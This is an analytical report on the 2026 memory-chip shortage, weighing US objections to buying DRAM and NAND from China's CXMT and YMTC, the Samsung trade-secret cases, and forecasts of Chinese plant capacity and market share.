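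Cook's proposal to use Chinese chips only in China would help other buyers only if Apple's orders led CXMT to produce more than it otherwise would have. Suppose Apple needs 100 units of DRAM, 20 of them for devices it sells in China. If it buys those 20 from CXMT, it needs 20 fewer from its three existing suppliers. But CXMT's output for 2026 was already sold out, so Apple's 20 units would have to come from another customer's share, probably that of a Chinese phone or server maker. That customer would then try to buy 20 units from the same three suppliers. Apple's gain would reduce the supply available to everyone else by the same amount.

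### Why buyers hold back

Even where they may legally buy from CXMT, PC makers have bought little. One PC executive told Nikkei that buyers have to keep a low profile because the three big memory makers hold more than 90% of the market. "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment," the executive said.

Customers have reason to fear retaliation, because in a shortage a supplier can punish them simply by giving a larger share of its chips to someone else. They could never prove that this was retaliation. Contracts also offered less protection than before, since Samsung had begun reviewing some of its supply agreements about once a quarter.

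Memory makers also have grievances about how customers treated them in the past. In June, Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, told The Wall Street Journal that during the last slump Micron had warned "a couple of the customers" that their aggressive demands on price were not constructive. He said that poor prices and margins had shut down much of the industry's investment in 2023. MacRumors' *Micron Suggests Apple Helped Cause Memory Price Crisis* (2026) takes his remarks as a hint at Apple. In October, the Journal reported that flash storage suppliers Apple had once "bullied" were "getting their revenge" during the shortage. Micron also urged the Trump administration to reject Apple's plan to buy from CXMT and YMTC, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026).

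These episodes make the fear credible, but in none of them is a memory maker known to have cut a customer's supply for buying from CXMT. The direct evidence is also narrower than the press coverage suggests, because TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) all rely on the same Nikkei report and its anonymous sources. TechRadar puts fear of the suppliers ahead of fear of Washington, while the other two mention both without ranking them.

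The decision to keep notebooks with CXMT memory out of the United States makes much more sense as a response to the Pentagon's list and to the lawmakers who want tougher restrictions on CXMT than as fear of the suppliers. Samsung has no obvious reason to care whether a laptop with CXMT memory is sold in Berlin or Boston.

Chinese brands also fit the theory poorly. Lenovo and Xiaomi buy from CXMT openly, although they operate in the same tight market as HP. Perhaps they have less to fear, because CXMT gives priority to Chinese customers and could replace part of any supply they lost. HP would not have that fallback. Apple was also open about its plan, but it is a far larger customer than most, and what happened to the plan is unlikely to have encouraged smaller companies to follow.

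CXMT's full order book may be enough to explain the small quantities. Buyers could not reserve its chips beyond the current quarter, so HP, Acer and Asus might have bought only a little even without fear of offending the three big memory makers. The executive's remark suggests that this fear did reduce how much they tried to buy, but nobody outside these companies can tell by how much. If HP buys much more for its notebooks outside the United States once CXMT has chips to spare, short supply was probably the main limit in 2026. If HP's orders stay small even then, while the big three still have to ration their chips, fear will look like the better explanation.

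## The case for keeping Chinese memory out of US products

Members of Congress were already seeking restrictions on CXMT before the memory shortage began. In May 2025, Senators James Risch, Chuck Schumer, Mike Crapo and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, urging him to put the company on the Entity List (Office of Senator Schumer, 2025). They were worried about the technology CXMT could obtain and did not mention Americans buying its chips.

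By July 2026 those purchases were the main issue. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick to oppose them. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) gives their three recommendations:

1. The Commerce Department should tighten its restrictions on YMTC and speed up a review of whether to put CXMT on the Entity List.
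2. The government should bar American companies from buying memory from either firm for AI systems, data centers, federal computers or critical infrastructure.
3. Washington should work with South Korea, Japan, the European Union and other allies to keep the two firms out of allied supply chains.

The proposed purchasing ban does not mention consumer laptops or phones, the products for which HP and Apple were testing Chinese memory. Putting CXMT on the Entity List would mainly restrict American firms' sales to it, not their purchases from it.

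Two weeks later, seven senators led by Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for much more in a letter to Tim Cook (Office of Senator Schumer, 2026). They urged Apple to keep CXMT and YMTC memory out of every product, wherever Apple sold it, though Apple was legally free to refuse.

### Military ties

Moolenaar and Whitesides wrote that China's leading memory makers are "closely intertwined with the Chinese military" and that every American purchase would "directly subsidize" the army's development of memory technology. They rely on the Pentagon's designation of CXMT and on military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of having civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. Neither July letter cites a contract or a payment between CXMT and the army.

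The claim that buying from CXMT directly supports the Chinese army is hard to defend. A buyer's money goes to CXMT, and any profit belongs to its shareholders. The seven senators say state-owned shareholders held more than 35% of the company before its listing, so public bodies would benefit, but those bodies are not the army. A more defensible claim is that American orders would strengthen a company whose technology the army could use, though that is true of many Chinese electronics firms. The Pentagon's designation sets CXMT apart from them, and the company is challenging it in court.

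Sobolik (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Trump Administration Strikes a Big Blow to China's Chip Chain* that Beijing could tamper with the firmware (built-in software) of Chinese memory to steal data or sabotage American systems, but cites no case of tampering. The risk is more plausible for YMTC's products than for CXMT's, because a solid-state drive has a controller that runs updatable firmware and an ordinary DRAM chip does not. A congressional ban that takes effect in December 2027 will stop federal agencies from buying products that contain either firm's chips, so federal computers, an obvious target, should have less of this memory in future.

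### Dependence on a rival state

Beijing could also use memory as leverage without tampering with it. Sobolik points out that China halted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a territorial dispute and restricted exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in 2025.

In *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, Akhter (2026) expects Apple to repeat the mistake of depending on a Chinese supply chain. Akhter, a regulatory lawyer at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, notes that by 2015 Apple was investing $55 billion a year in its supply chain there. Apple has since struggled to move assembly elsewhere. Its contractor Foxconn recalled hundreds of Chinese engineers from Indian factories amid reports that Chinese officials wanted to curb transfers of equipment and technology to India.

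Some of Akhter's other examples don't fit as well. Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to a state-owned operator in 2018 and removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese store in 2024. It did both because it wants to sell in China, which would give Beijing leverage even if Apple never bought a Chinese memory chip.

Memory is also easier to replace than an assembly network. Ordinary DRAM follows public standards, and a company that buys some from CXMT can keep Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as qualified suppliers. *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, answers the dependence argument by saying that CXMT is at least three process generations behind. It predicts that US equipment controls will confine the company to devices that do not need the best memory, and that by 2028 the big makers will have added enough capacity that customers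 won't want CXMT's chips.

That forecast is less certain than the essay suggests. Its author concedes that companies that have already qualified CXMT may keep using it for cheap products. They could come to depend on it for those products, and a cutoff would hurt most in another shortage, when other suppliers have nothing to spare. But this was a distant prospect in 2026. HP, Acer and Asus were buying very little from CXMT, and Akhter himself writes that all of CXMT's output was already going to Chinese customers.

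### The next slump and the new American plants

According to Sobolik, Micron officials have warned members of Congress that China could come to dominate memory as it did solar panels, lithium batteries and rare earth refining. Akhter uses the history of the DRAM market to explain how this could happen. In 1995, ten suppliers held about 80% of the market. Prices later fell below cost, companies that could not absorb the losses left, and only three large suppliers remain.

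State backing could decide who grows during the next slump, even if CXMT never undercuts its rivals. Suppose a gigabyte of DRAM costs $3 to make, half of it depreciation on machines already bought. If the price falls to $2, every maker loses $1 a gigabyte on paper, but each still earns 50 cents more than it spends running its plants, so nobody stops production. But replacing the machines will eventually cost $1.50 a gigabyte, and sales contribute only 50 cents of that. A company whose state shareholders supply the other dollar can keep expanding, while Micron has to borrow or cut back.

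After the 2023 memory crash, CXMT kept expanding despite a heavy loss while, by Micron's account, much of the industry stopped investing. CXMT has had state backing since it began as the "506 Project", which drew on about 54 billion yuan of provincial funds, according to The Hill (2022).

But Akhter goes too far in claiming that CXMT could sell below cost indefinitely. Two of the government rescues he describes failed. Qimonda collapsed despite several German bailouts, and the Japanese maker Elpida went bankrupt less than three years after receiving 30 billion yen of public money. China has been more patient than Germany or Japan, but nobody knows how much it would pay to keep a much larger CXMT growing through a long slump.

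The opponents also disagree about CXMT's prices. Sobolik says that by some measures the two Chinese firms undercut their competitors by 15%. The seven senators say CXMT sometimes charges more than its rivals and has recently raised prices for existing customers. They argue that Apple would therefore save little, but in the same letter they warn that subsidized Chinese capacity drives prices below market levels. Both claims could be true at different times, if prices are high in the shortage and low in the slump. The danger to American plants therefore lies mostly in the future, because Micron could sell everything it made in 2026.

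The ChinaTalk author argues that memory differs from solar panels because companies win by reaching the next process first, not by selling at the lowest price. That is a good reason to doubt that CXMT will take over the most advanced products, but it is less reassuring for makers of ordinary DDR5.

Keeping Chinese memory out of American products would not prevent most of the harm that opponents of its use fear. CXMT sells almost entirely within China. If Chinese device makers switch to CXMT in a slump, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will have to find other buyers for their chips, which will push prices down in the United States too. A boycott would protect American plants only to the extent that American orders would otherwise let CXMT grow beyond what Chinese demand alone allows.

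### Who would gain

Micron has the most obvious stake. *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Banks, says Micron plans to spend $250 billion on projects in New York, Idaho and Virginia, creating 90,000 jobs and eventually making 40% of its DRAM in the United States. Akhter puts Micron's commitment at about $200 billion. The news report also says an influx of cheap Chinese memory could endanger such projects, which already needed federal incentives to be viable.

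SK hynix is investing about $4 billion in a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that will package HBM for AI processors. The plant is much less exposed to Chinese competition than Micron's, because Apple and HP wanted ordinary DRAM from CXMT, which would not compete with HBM packaged there.

Four of the seven senators who wrote to Apple represent states where these companies are building plants: Banks (Indiana), Schumer (New York), and Crapo and Risch (Idaho). In his office's statement about the letter, Schumer promised to protect Upstate New York's "semiconductor superhighway". The other three signers, Jeanne Shaheen, Andy Kim and Pete Ricketts, represent states without such plants, so local jobs cannot be the only motive for the letter.

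Apple and Micron took their dispute to the White House. *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) describes President Trump's choice as one between cheaper electronics and domestic chip production. Apple's chief executive had a close relationship with Trump, and Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, was building one. Mehrotra attended a White House event in July for Trump-branded savings accounts for children, and Trump praised him in several social media posts.

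Some of the gains from keeping Chinese memory out of US products would go to Chinese companies. CXMT was sold out, so any chips that Apple and HP did not buy would probably go to Lenovo, Xiaomi and other Chinese brands, which would not have to bid against American buyers for them.

Akhter's interests are mixed. He says his employer would benefit from the larger allied output he wants, but that his position would also keep a low-cost supplier out of the Western supply chain in the near term.

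### Help for China's AI hardware

The May 2025 letter was mainly about HBM. The four senators wrote that by some estimates CXMT was only three years behind the leaders and planned to produce HBM3, an earlier generation of HBM, by early 2026. They wanted Commerce to put CXMT on the Entity List and apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

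Opponents fear that American purchases would fund this work. The ChinaTalk author takes the concern seriously, but argues that orders for ordinary memory might also draw CXMT away from HBM. Ordinary DRAM was very profitable, while a new HBM line would at first produce many defective stacks. With enough good customers for DDR5, CXMT might give HBM 15% of its capacity instead of the 20% the author expected.

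Neither effect would have been large in 2026. CXMT was already sold out and highly profitable, so an order from Apple would have added little to the money it had for HBM and given it little new reason to make less HBM. American orders would matter more in a slump, when CXMT might otherwise have idle lines and less cash.

The knowledge CXMT could gain from Apple is a stronger reason for concern than the money. The ChinaTalk article predicts that if Apple qualified CXMT's phone memory, Apple's engineers would help CXMT make chips that exceed the industry standard, and some of those improvements would carry over to HBM. It expects the gain to be modest because CXMT's large Chinese customers already push it beyond the minimum. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, has said "there isn't a lot of customization"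 in the memory Apple buys. If so, Apple would have less to teach CXMT. US rules also already limit what Apple may share.

### The Korean trade-secret cases

South Korean courts have convicted former Samsung employees of leaking the company's 18-nanometer DRAM process to CXMT. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on the process and in 2016 became the first company to develop it, according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (Chae, 2026). CXMT began mass-producing 18-nanometer DRAM in 2023.

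One of those convicted is a former Samsung manager named Kim, who became CXMT's first head of development. Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* reports that the Seoul High Court sentenced him to six years and four months in prison in April 2026. The Supreme Court had ordered a retrial because lower courts had treated some acts of acquiring and disclosing secrets as a single offense.

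Another is Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for 28 years. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison that same week. Yang (2026) reports in *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* that CXMT had paid him about 2.9 billion won over six years. In October the High Court cut the sentence to five years. Lee (2026) reports in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* that the court found he had compiled information on equipment investment but had not worked directly on development, and that he was helping as a witness in other cases.

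The evidence includes documents and testimony. A chip process has a recipe that specifies which machines to use, in what order and under what conditions. Investigators found that one Samsung engineer had copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages before leaving the company. They also found a presentation file on a server, containing photographs of Samsung's recipe. Chae writes that after the engineer joined CXMT, the company quickly completed its own 615-step recipe. The engineer is now a fugitive in China.

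CXMT's staff also acted as though they had something to hide. Executives referred to Samsung by a code name, and some Korean recruits joined through a fertilizer company that CXMT had set up. Jeon confirmed a security instruction telling staff to send four heart symbols on WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them from traveling.

Jeon's testimony is less reliable than the documents. He denied the charges throughout his first trial, then told the appeal court he was "100%" certain that CXMT had used Samsung's recipe. But he also said he knew nothing about the 18-nanometer process, and he had an interest in a shorter sentence. He inferred the recipe's origin from a 1.5 trillion won "one-pass" investment in 2018, which he said no company would make without a recipe that was sure to work. Chae describes a one-pass investment as ordering all the equipment for a plant's target capacity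 at once. Jin (2026), in *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*, describes it as buying the minimum needed for development and trial production. On Jin's definition, CXMT risked less, so Jeon's inference is weaker.

Six other defendants are awaiting a verdict on February 17, 2027. Prosecutors have asked for sentences of three to 15 years. On December 3, the lawyer for an engineer who worked on photolithography, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers, argued that no email, message or file record shows the engineer handling the disputed documents. Another defendant's lawyer said his client had drawn plans only up to step 309 of the 615. Most of the defendants say that they did not know the recipe was stolen and that Korean engineers developed the process from their own experience and memory.

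Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won of revenue in 2024 alone. This is probably too high. CXMT's revenue that year was about 5 trillion won, so the estimate could be right only if Samsung would otherwise have made nearly all of CXMT's sales, or if competition from CXMT also forced down the prices of Samsung's other chips.

American opponents make little use of the Korean cases. None of the letters from Congress mentions them, though the seven senators did ask Apple whether Chinese memory relies on American or allied companies' intellectual property. The cases support the claim that CXMT built part of its business on stolen work, which neither the Pentagon's designation nor CXMT's low prices can establish. They don't show how much of its current technology came from Samsung, since CXMT also licensed Qimonda's patents and has moved on to newer processes. Samsung itself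 may not see the theft as a reason for a boycott. When Hess's article appeared, DIGITIMES was also carrying a headline saying Samsung was considering Chinese DRAM for budget phones in China.

### Would a China-only limit hold?

To answer the security objections, Apple proposed using Chinese memory only in devices for China. The seven senators replied that the limit "cannot be expected to hold", because once the chips were qualified, Apple could extend their use worldwide with a single procurement decision.

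They are right that once a chip has passed qualification for a particular phone, using it in the same model elsewhere should take far less effort. Apple considered a similar arrangement in 2022, which would have put YMTC's memory in certain iPhones in China, according to ThePrint. Schumer led the effort to stop that deal (MacRumors, *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips*, 2026).

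Even if Apple could easily decide to sell iPhones with CXMT memory in the United States, it might not, because doing so would provoke the same senators and might lead Congress to ban the chips outright. As of August, HP, Acer and Asus had kept their notebooks with CXMT memory out of the American market. But they were willing to sell them in countries other than China, which gives the senators some support. Sales limited to China at first might well expand to most of the world while still excluding the United States.

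Akhter argues that Apple's approval would help turn CXMT into a global competitor even if every chip stayed in China. He quotes a note from analysts at the bank Citi that called Apple's mere interest "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". Other buyers might then trust CXMT without testing its chips as much themselves. But Akhter also writes that CXMT has already met Apple's standards, although Apple was still testing the chips.

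This reputational benefit would probably outlast the shortage, so it is a better argument against Apple's plan than the extra revenue. Its size depends on how much foreign buyers already trust CXMT, and three international PC brands had approved its memory without Apple's help.

### Khanna and SEMI

Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, also opposes greater dependence on Chinese memory, but he blames the Trump administration for making it more likely. In a July letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he cites reports that the Commerce Department had delayed grants to Samsung and SK hynix under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip plants. He also asks whether the department is demanding equity stakes in exchange for the grants. In his view, this uncertainty discourages investment in new plants and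 could push device makers toward CXMT.

Khanna's argument is stronger for future plants than for the 2026 shortage. SK hynix was due $458 million for its HBM plant in Indiana, and Samsung was due $4.74 billion for a Texas project that will make processors and other logic chips. Neither plant would have produced ordinary memory for laptops and phones, even if the grants had been paid in full and on time. Unreliable grants could still make companies reluctant to build the memory plants that would ease the next shortage.

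SEMI, a trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, warned four cabinet members in a letter against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026). It expected the industry's memory capacity to grow 19% a year, but demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future. Instead of broad intervention, it proposed tax relief to make consumer electronics cheaper and supported long-term purchase contracts.

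SEMI's members include Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which were selling memory at record prices and had good reason to want the market left alone. SEMI's tax proposal would also benefit them. Tax relief would help people buy more phones and laptops without increasing the supply of memory, so device makers would bid more for the same chips, and much of the money would go to the memory makers.

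## How much capacity is planned and when it will produce chips

The supply of Chinese memory will probably grow a great deal, as both the device makers who want it and the lawmakers who want to keep it out assume. But much less will arrive in 2027 than the headlines suggest. CXMT and YMTC have published little about their new plants, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to Nikkei and Reuters. Many of the reported figures also combine running plants with plants that nobody has begun to build.

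### What Nikkei reported in February

According to the people who spoke to Nikkei Asia, CXMT was expanding plants in Shanghai that would together have two or three times the capacity of its home base in Hefei. It planned to install equipment around the second half of 2026 and start production in 2027. The plants would make DRAM for servers, computers, cars and other electronics, and CXMT was also adding HBM lines in the city. YMTC was building its third plant in Wuhan and also aimed to start production in 2027. It had decided to use half the plant for DRAM, although its business until then had been NAND.

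Nikkei named none of its sources for these details, and neither company answered its questions. At least one source worked for a YMTC supplier. Suppliers see orders early, but they also benefit when investors expect more orders. The one outside expert who spoke on the record, Gary Huang of Yole Group, said Yole's supply chain checks also showed Chinese makers expanding, but Yole's forecasts were far more modest than the plans.

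Reuters later reported the same projects from its own unnamed sources, so there is little doubt that both companies are building. The sizes and dates are less certain, and some later reports made them sound firmer than they were. Nikkei's sources said production would start in 2027, but Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output* described this as a target for volume production in 2027. At a plant this large, full volume could easily come more than a year after the first wafers.

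### CXMT's three plants and the next three

On August 3, 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT was running two plants in Hefei and one in Beijing, each able to process about 100,000 wafers per month. It was building new plants in Shanghai and Hefei and talking to officials elsewhere about another. Once all of these were fully operational, its capacity could double to more than 600,000 wafers per month.

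Reuters' total is hard to reconcile with Nikkei's account. If Hefei has a capacity of 200,000 wafers per month, two or three times as much would give Shanghai alone 400,000 to 600,000, but Reuters' total leaves room for only a little over 300,000 from all the new plants together. Nikkei's sources may have been comparing Shanghai with a single Hefei plant, which would put Shanghai at 200,000 to 300,000, or they may have had a later stage of construction in mind. The Reuters figure is safer to use because it is based on a count of plants rather than a ratio.

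The sixth plant would be CXMT's second in Beijing, in the same suburb, Yizhuang, as the first. In August CXMT was still in early talks about financing, and nobody had disclosed the plant's capacity. CXMT was asking the local development zone for at least 60 million yuan (about $9 million), a tiny part of the $10 billion or more that an advanced DRAM plant usually costs.

*中 CXMT 점유율 10% 추격…삼성·SK, 수십조 증설 서두른다* (Kwon, 2026) includes the Beijing plant in the total of 600,000 wafers. Reuters gave that total for an earlier list of projects, which included a facility under discussion in an unnamed location. That facility may have been the Beijing plant, or the Beijing plant's capacity may be additional to the 600,000 wafers.

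CXMT almost certainly has three running plants, though accounts differ. Its chief executive still spoke of three in November, which also means that none of the new plants had started regular production by then. Leong (2026), in *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage*, gives CXMT two plants and 200,000 wafers per month, apparently because he counts Hefei as one plant.

### 720,000 wafers or 350,000?

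In July the research firm Citrini published figures for CXMT that many readers misunderstood. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) reports that Citrini expects 350,000 to 375,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. The headline seems to describe an eighteenfold increase since 2020, but if 720,000 were a monthly figure, Citrini's forecast would mean that output was about to fall by about half.

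The 720,000 wafers are CXMT's output for a whole quarter, while the other figures are monthly. That is equivalent to 240,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025. CXMT had therefore grown sixfold since 2020, and Citrini expected it to grow by another 46 to 56% in 2026. The research firm Omdia also estimated 240,000 per month, according to a Chosun Biz report posted on SemiWiki.

The three remaining figures for CXMT's current size are fairly consistent. CXMT processed an estimated 240,000 wafers a month in late 2025. Wang and colleagues put its capacity at 265,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, and Reuters reported a rounded figure of 300,000 for its capacity seven months later.

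Omdia disagreed with Citrini and thought CXMT's production had peaked in the fourth quarter of 2025 and would stagnate throughout 2026, because US rules limited CXMT's access to advanced tools. In the abstract of a market report sold by GII Korea, TrendForce expected CXMT to increase its bit output faster than any other maker in 2026, through expansion and better yield.

CXMT's sales fit TrendForce's forecast better. Its third-quarter revenue grew much faster than the industry's. If its prices rose as much as the industry average, it shipped about 58% more bits than a year earlier. The real increase was probably smaller, because makers had sold much of their HBM at prices agreed in advance, so the price of the ordinary memory that CXMT sells must have risen by more than the average. But CXMT's prices would have had to rise about 60% more than the industry's for its shipments to have stayed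 flat. Omdia could still be partly right about wafers, since some of the extra bits came from better yield and a better process.

Many sources give a forecast of 350,000 wafers per month for CXMT by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) takes it from the website TechPowerUp, and a Korean brokerage note, *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (2026), also includes it. These sources may all rely on the same one or two estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence. CXMT was at 300,000 in August, so it would have had to add capacity for another 50,000 wafers per month at its three existing plants in five months, or open a new plant ahead of schedule. It may have come close, but the figure is still a forecast.

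### YMTC's third plant and two more

In April, Reuters reported that YMTC planned two plants in addition to the third one in Wuhan. Its first two plants could together process 200,000 wafers per month. Each of the three new ones would eventually process 100,000, bringing the company's total to 500,000. Reuters could not find out where YMTC would build the last two or when they would open.

The third plant is much further along. By April the building was finished and YMTC was installing equipment, more than half of it Chinese. Two of Reuters' sources said the plant should start operating late in 2026 and be able to process 50,000 wafers per month by 2027. Nikkei's sources had said production would start in 2027. heise's *SSDs* estimated in April that it would take more than six months for all the machines to arrive and mass production to begin, so production would start at the end of October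 at the earliest.

These dates are mostly compatible, since the plant could process its first wafers in late 2026 and reach significant output in 2027. "By 2027" could also mean either January or December of that year. Nobody has given a date for the plant's second 50,000 wafers. If that half takes another year, the plant will not reach full capacity until 2028.

It is also unclear how much of the plant will make DRAM. Nikkei's sources said half. Two months later, Reuters' sources said all three new plants would make some DRAM, but the amount would depend on how well YMTC's chips turned out. YMTC had sent samples of low-power DRAM to customers and expected their feedback by the end of 2026. Large volumes are therefore unlikely before well into 2027, even if the feedback is good.

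If half of the first 50,000 wafers go to DRAM, those 25,000 would be about 1% of the world's DRAM capacity. The other 25,000 would increase YMTC's NAND capacity by an eighth.

The table shows where each plant stood in late 2026, with capacity in wafers per month.

| Plant | Planned or current capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, Hefei (two plants) | about 100,000 each | running |
| CXMT, Beijing | about 100,000 | running |
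| CXMT, Shanghai | probably 200,000 to 300,000 | equipment due from mid-2026, production in 2027 |
| CXMT, new Hefei plant | undisclosed | under construction |
| CXMT, second Beijing plant | undisclosed | early financing talks in August |
| YMTC, Wuhan (first two plants) | 160,000 to 200,000 in total | running |
| YMTC, third Wuhan plant | 50,000 by 2027, later 100,000 | due to start around the end of 2026 |
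| YMTC, two further plants | 100,000 each | planned, no place or date |

### From empty building to saleable chips

According to Leong, CXMT can build a cleanroom, the first stage of a memory plant, in about 12 months, while its rivals need roughly two years. This shortens only the first stage. The company then has to install and adjust the machines, run test wafers and find out what is causing defects in the chips.

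Yield improves slowly because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. The recipe in the Korean trade-secret cases had 615. If each step ruined one chip in a thousand, 54% would survive them all. To reach 88%, which is within the normal range for a mature line, engineers would have to cut the losses to one in five thousand per step. Real defects are less evenly spread, but a small fault in a few steps can still ruin a large part of the output.

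Analysts cited in DIGITIMES's *YMTC to more than double capacity with new fabs* say that new capacity typically takes nine to twelve months to ramp. For example, a line built for 50,000 wafers per month that starts in January and climbs steadily to full volume by the end of December will process 300,000 wafers in its first year, compared with 600,000 in a year at full volume. If its yield rises from 54% to 88% over the year, it will make about 44% as many good chips as in a year at full volume and 88% yield, most of them in the second half.

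If CXMT's Shanghai plants start production in mid-2027, their first batch of machines would reach full output between April and July 2028. Companies seldom equip several hundred thousand wafers' worth of capacity at once, and any machines installed later would reach full output after that. If CXMT had the money to start building its second Beijing plant in January 2027, it might finish the cleanroom in early 2028, start production that summer and reach full output in the spring or summer of 2029.

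DIGITIMES also cites research estimates, first reported by the South China Morning Post, that China's memory capacity could grow by up to 140,000 wafers per month in 2026. The plant-by-plant figures add up to nearly the same amount, 135,000. CXMT would add 85,000 by growing from 265,000 to 350,000, and the first half of YMTC's third plant would add 50,000. The estimate is an upper limit because it requires CXMT to reach 350,000 on time and counts all of YMTC's 50,000 wafers in 2026, when the plant would barely have started. The same analysts expected the new capacity to have little effect on the global balance of supply and demand before 2027.

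### Why wafer counts overstate Chinese output

CXMT was forecast to nearly match Micron in wafer capacity by the end of 2026, with 350,000 wafers per month against Micron's 375,000 or 385,000, and several articles that summer said it was about to catch up. But by revenue, Micron had 23.3% of the DRAM market in the second quarter and CXMT had 9.5%, according to TrendForce figures cited in a September article by Kwon. In that quarter, Micron earned about two and a half times as much from perhaps 25% more wafers, because of its more advanced process and its sales of HBM and server memory.

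YMTC's share of the NAND market was also small for its capacity. By heise's figures, its two plants can process 1.9 to 2.4 million wafers a year, while SK hynix and Micron each process fewer than 2 million NAND wafers. But the bank UBS, cited by Reuters, gave YMTC 11.8% of the market in 2025, behind SK hynix with 16% and Micron with 13.3%. Either YMTC was getting less out of each wafer or it was not using all of its capacity.

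YMTC has since narrowed this gap without a new plant. In the second quarter of 2026 it ranked third in the world by NAND shipments. TrendForce put its share of bits shipped at 14%, and Counterpoint put it at 16.5%, as cited in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026). UBS had expected YMTC to pass 14% only in early 2027, although UBS may have been measuring share of revenue rather than bits. YMTC probably raised output from its existing buildings through some combination of higher yields, fuller production lines and chips with more layers.

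CXMT could do the same. In October it said it had begun mass production with its fifth-generation process, which it claims produces at least 50% more chips per wafer than the previous one. If that holds and CXMT converts all three of its existing plants, they will make as many chips as four and a half plants on the older process. The conversion could add as much to its 2027 output as the first lines in Shanghai. But a line produces less while engineers change its equipment, and yield on the new process will start low.

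### What the market-share forecasts imply

Yole expected CXMT's share of the world's DRAM capacity to rise from 11.1% to 13.9% by 2027. If world capacity grows 10% over that period, CXMT's capacity would grow about 38% (1.10 × 13.9 / 11.1 ≈ 1.38). Starting from 265,000 wafers per month, it would reach 365,000, roughly the level Citrini expected it to reach a year earlier.

In this example, the other makers grow from 889 units to 947. If CXMT meanwhile doubled its capacity to 222 units, its share would be 19%. Yole evidently did not expect the full program to be running in 2027.

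The result depends heavily on the assumed 10%. SEMI forecasts that memory capacity will grow 19% a year, or 42% over two years. Using that forecast instead, CXMT would have to grow by 77% to reach the same share, which is still less than doubling. SEMI's figure probably overstates the growth in DRAM wafers, because it covers all memory and may include gains from better processes.

The main forecasts measure different things, which explains some of the disagreement between them.

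| Forecaster | What it measures | Latest share given | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yole, for CXMT | wafer capacity | 11.1% | 13.9% by 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, for CXMT | wafer capacity | none | about 15% by 2028 |
| Counterpoint, for CXMT | bits | none | 11% in 2028 |
| UBS, for CXMT | unstated | about 7% in 2025 | about 10% in 2028 |
| Yole, for YMTC | wafer capacity | about 12% in 2025 | 15% by 2028 |
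| UBS, for YMTC | unstated | 11.8% in 2025 | over 14% by early 2027 |

Morgan Stanley's forecast, which Chen reports, is the most detailed. The bank thinks CXMT could have capacity for 500,000 wafers per month by 2028, almost double its capacity at the end of 2025 but well below the 600,000 or more that Reuters described. It also expects CXMT's bit shipments to grow 40% a year from 2025 to 2028. Shipments would then be 2.7 times as high with only 1.9 times as many wafers, so each wafer would have to produce about 45% more bits. That is close to the improvement CXMT claims for its fifth-generation process. The forecast can therefore be right only if CXMT moves nearly all of its production to that process by 2028 and gets yields as good as the old one's.

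Counterpoint must expect CXMT to grow more slowly than Morgan Stanley does. CXMT had 9% of the world's bits in 2025. If the total grew 20% a year, Morgan Stanley's growth rate would give CXMT about 14% in 2028, compared with Counterpoint's 11%. To reach 11%, CXMT would have to grow about 28% a year. The two firms disagree, probably about how quickly CXMT can bring its new lines and new process up to good yields.

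Forecasts for 2030 are much more speculative. Citrini thought CXMT could reach 950,000 wafers per month by then. Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, reports a goal that is even more ambitious than that forecast. Morgan Stanley's figures imply that the world will have DRAM capacity of about 3.3 million wafers per month in 2028. If CXMT then grew to 950,000 by 2030 and no other maker added capacity, it would have about 25% of the total. To reach 30%, CXMT would have to exceed Citrini's forecast or its rivals would have to cut capacity. Reaching 30% of revenue would be even harder.

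### What Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are adding

CXMT's rivals are also expanding. Micron's first new Idaho plant is due to start at around the same time as CXMT's Shanghai plants.

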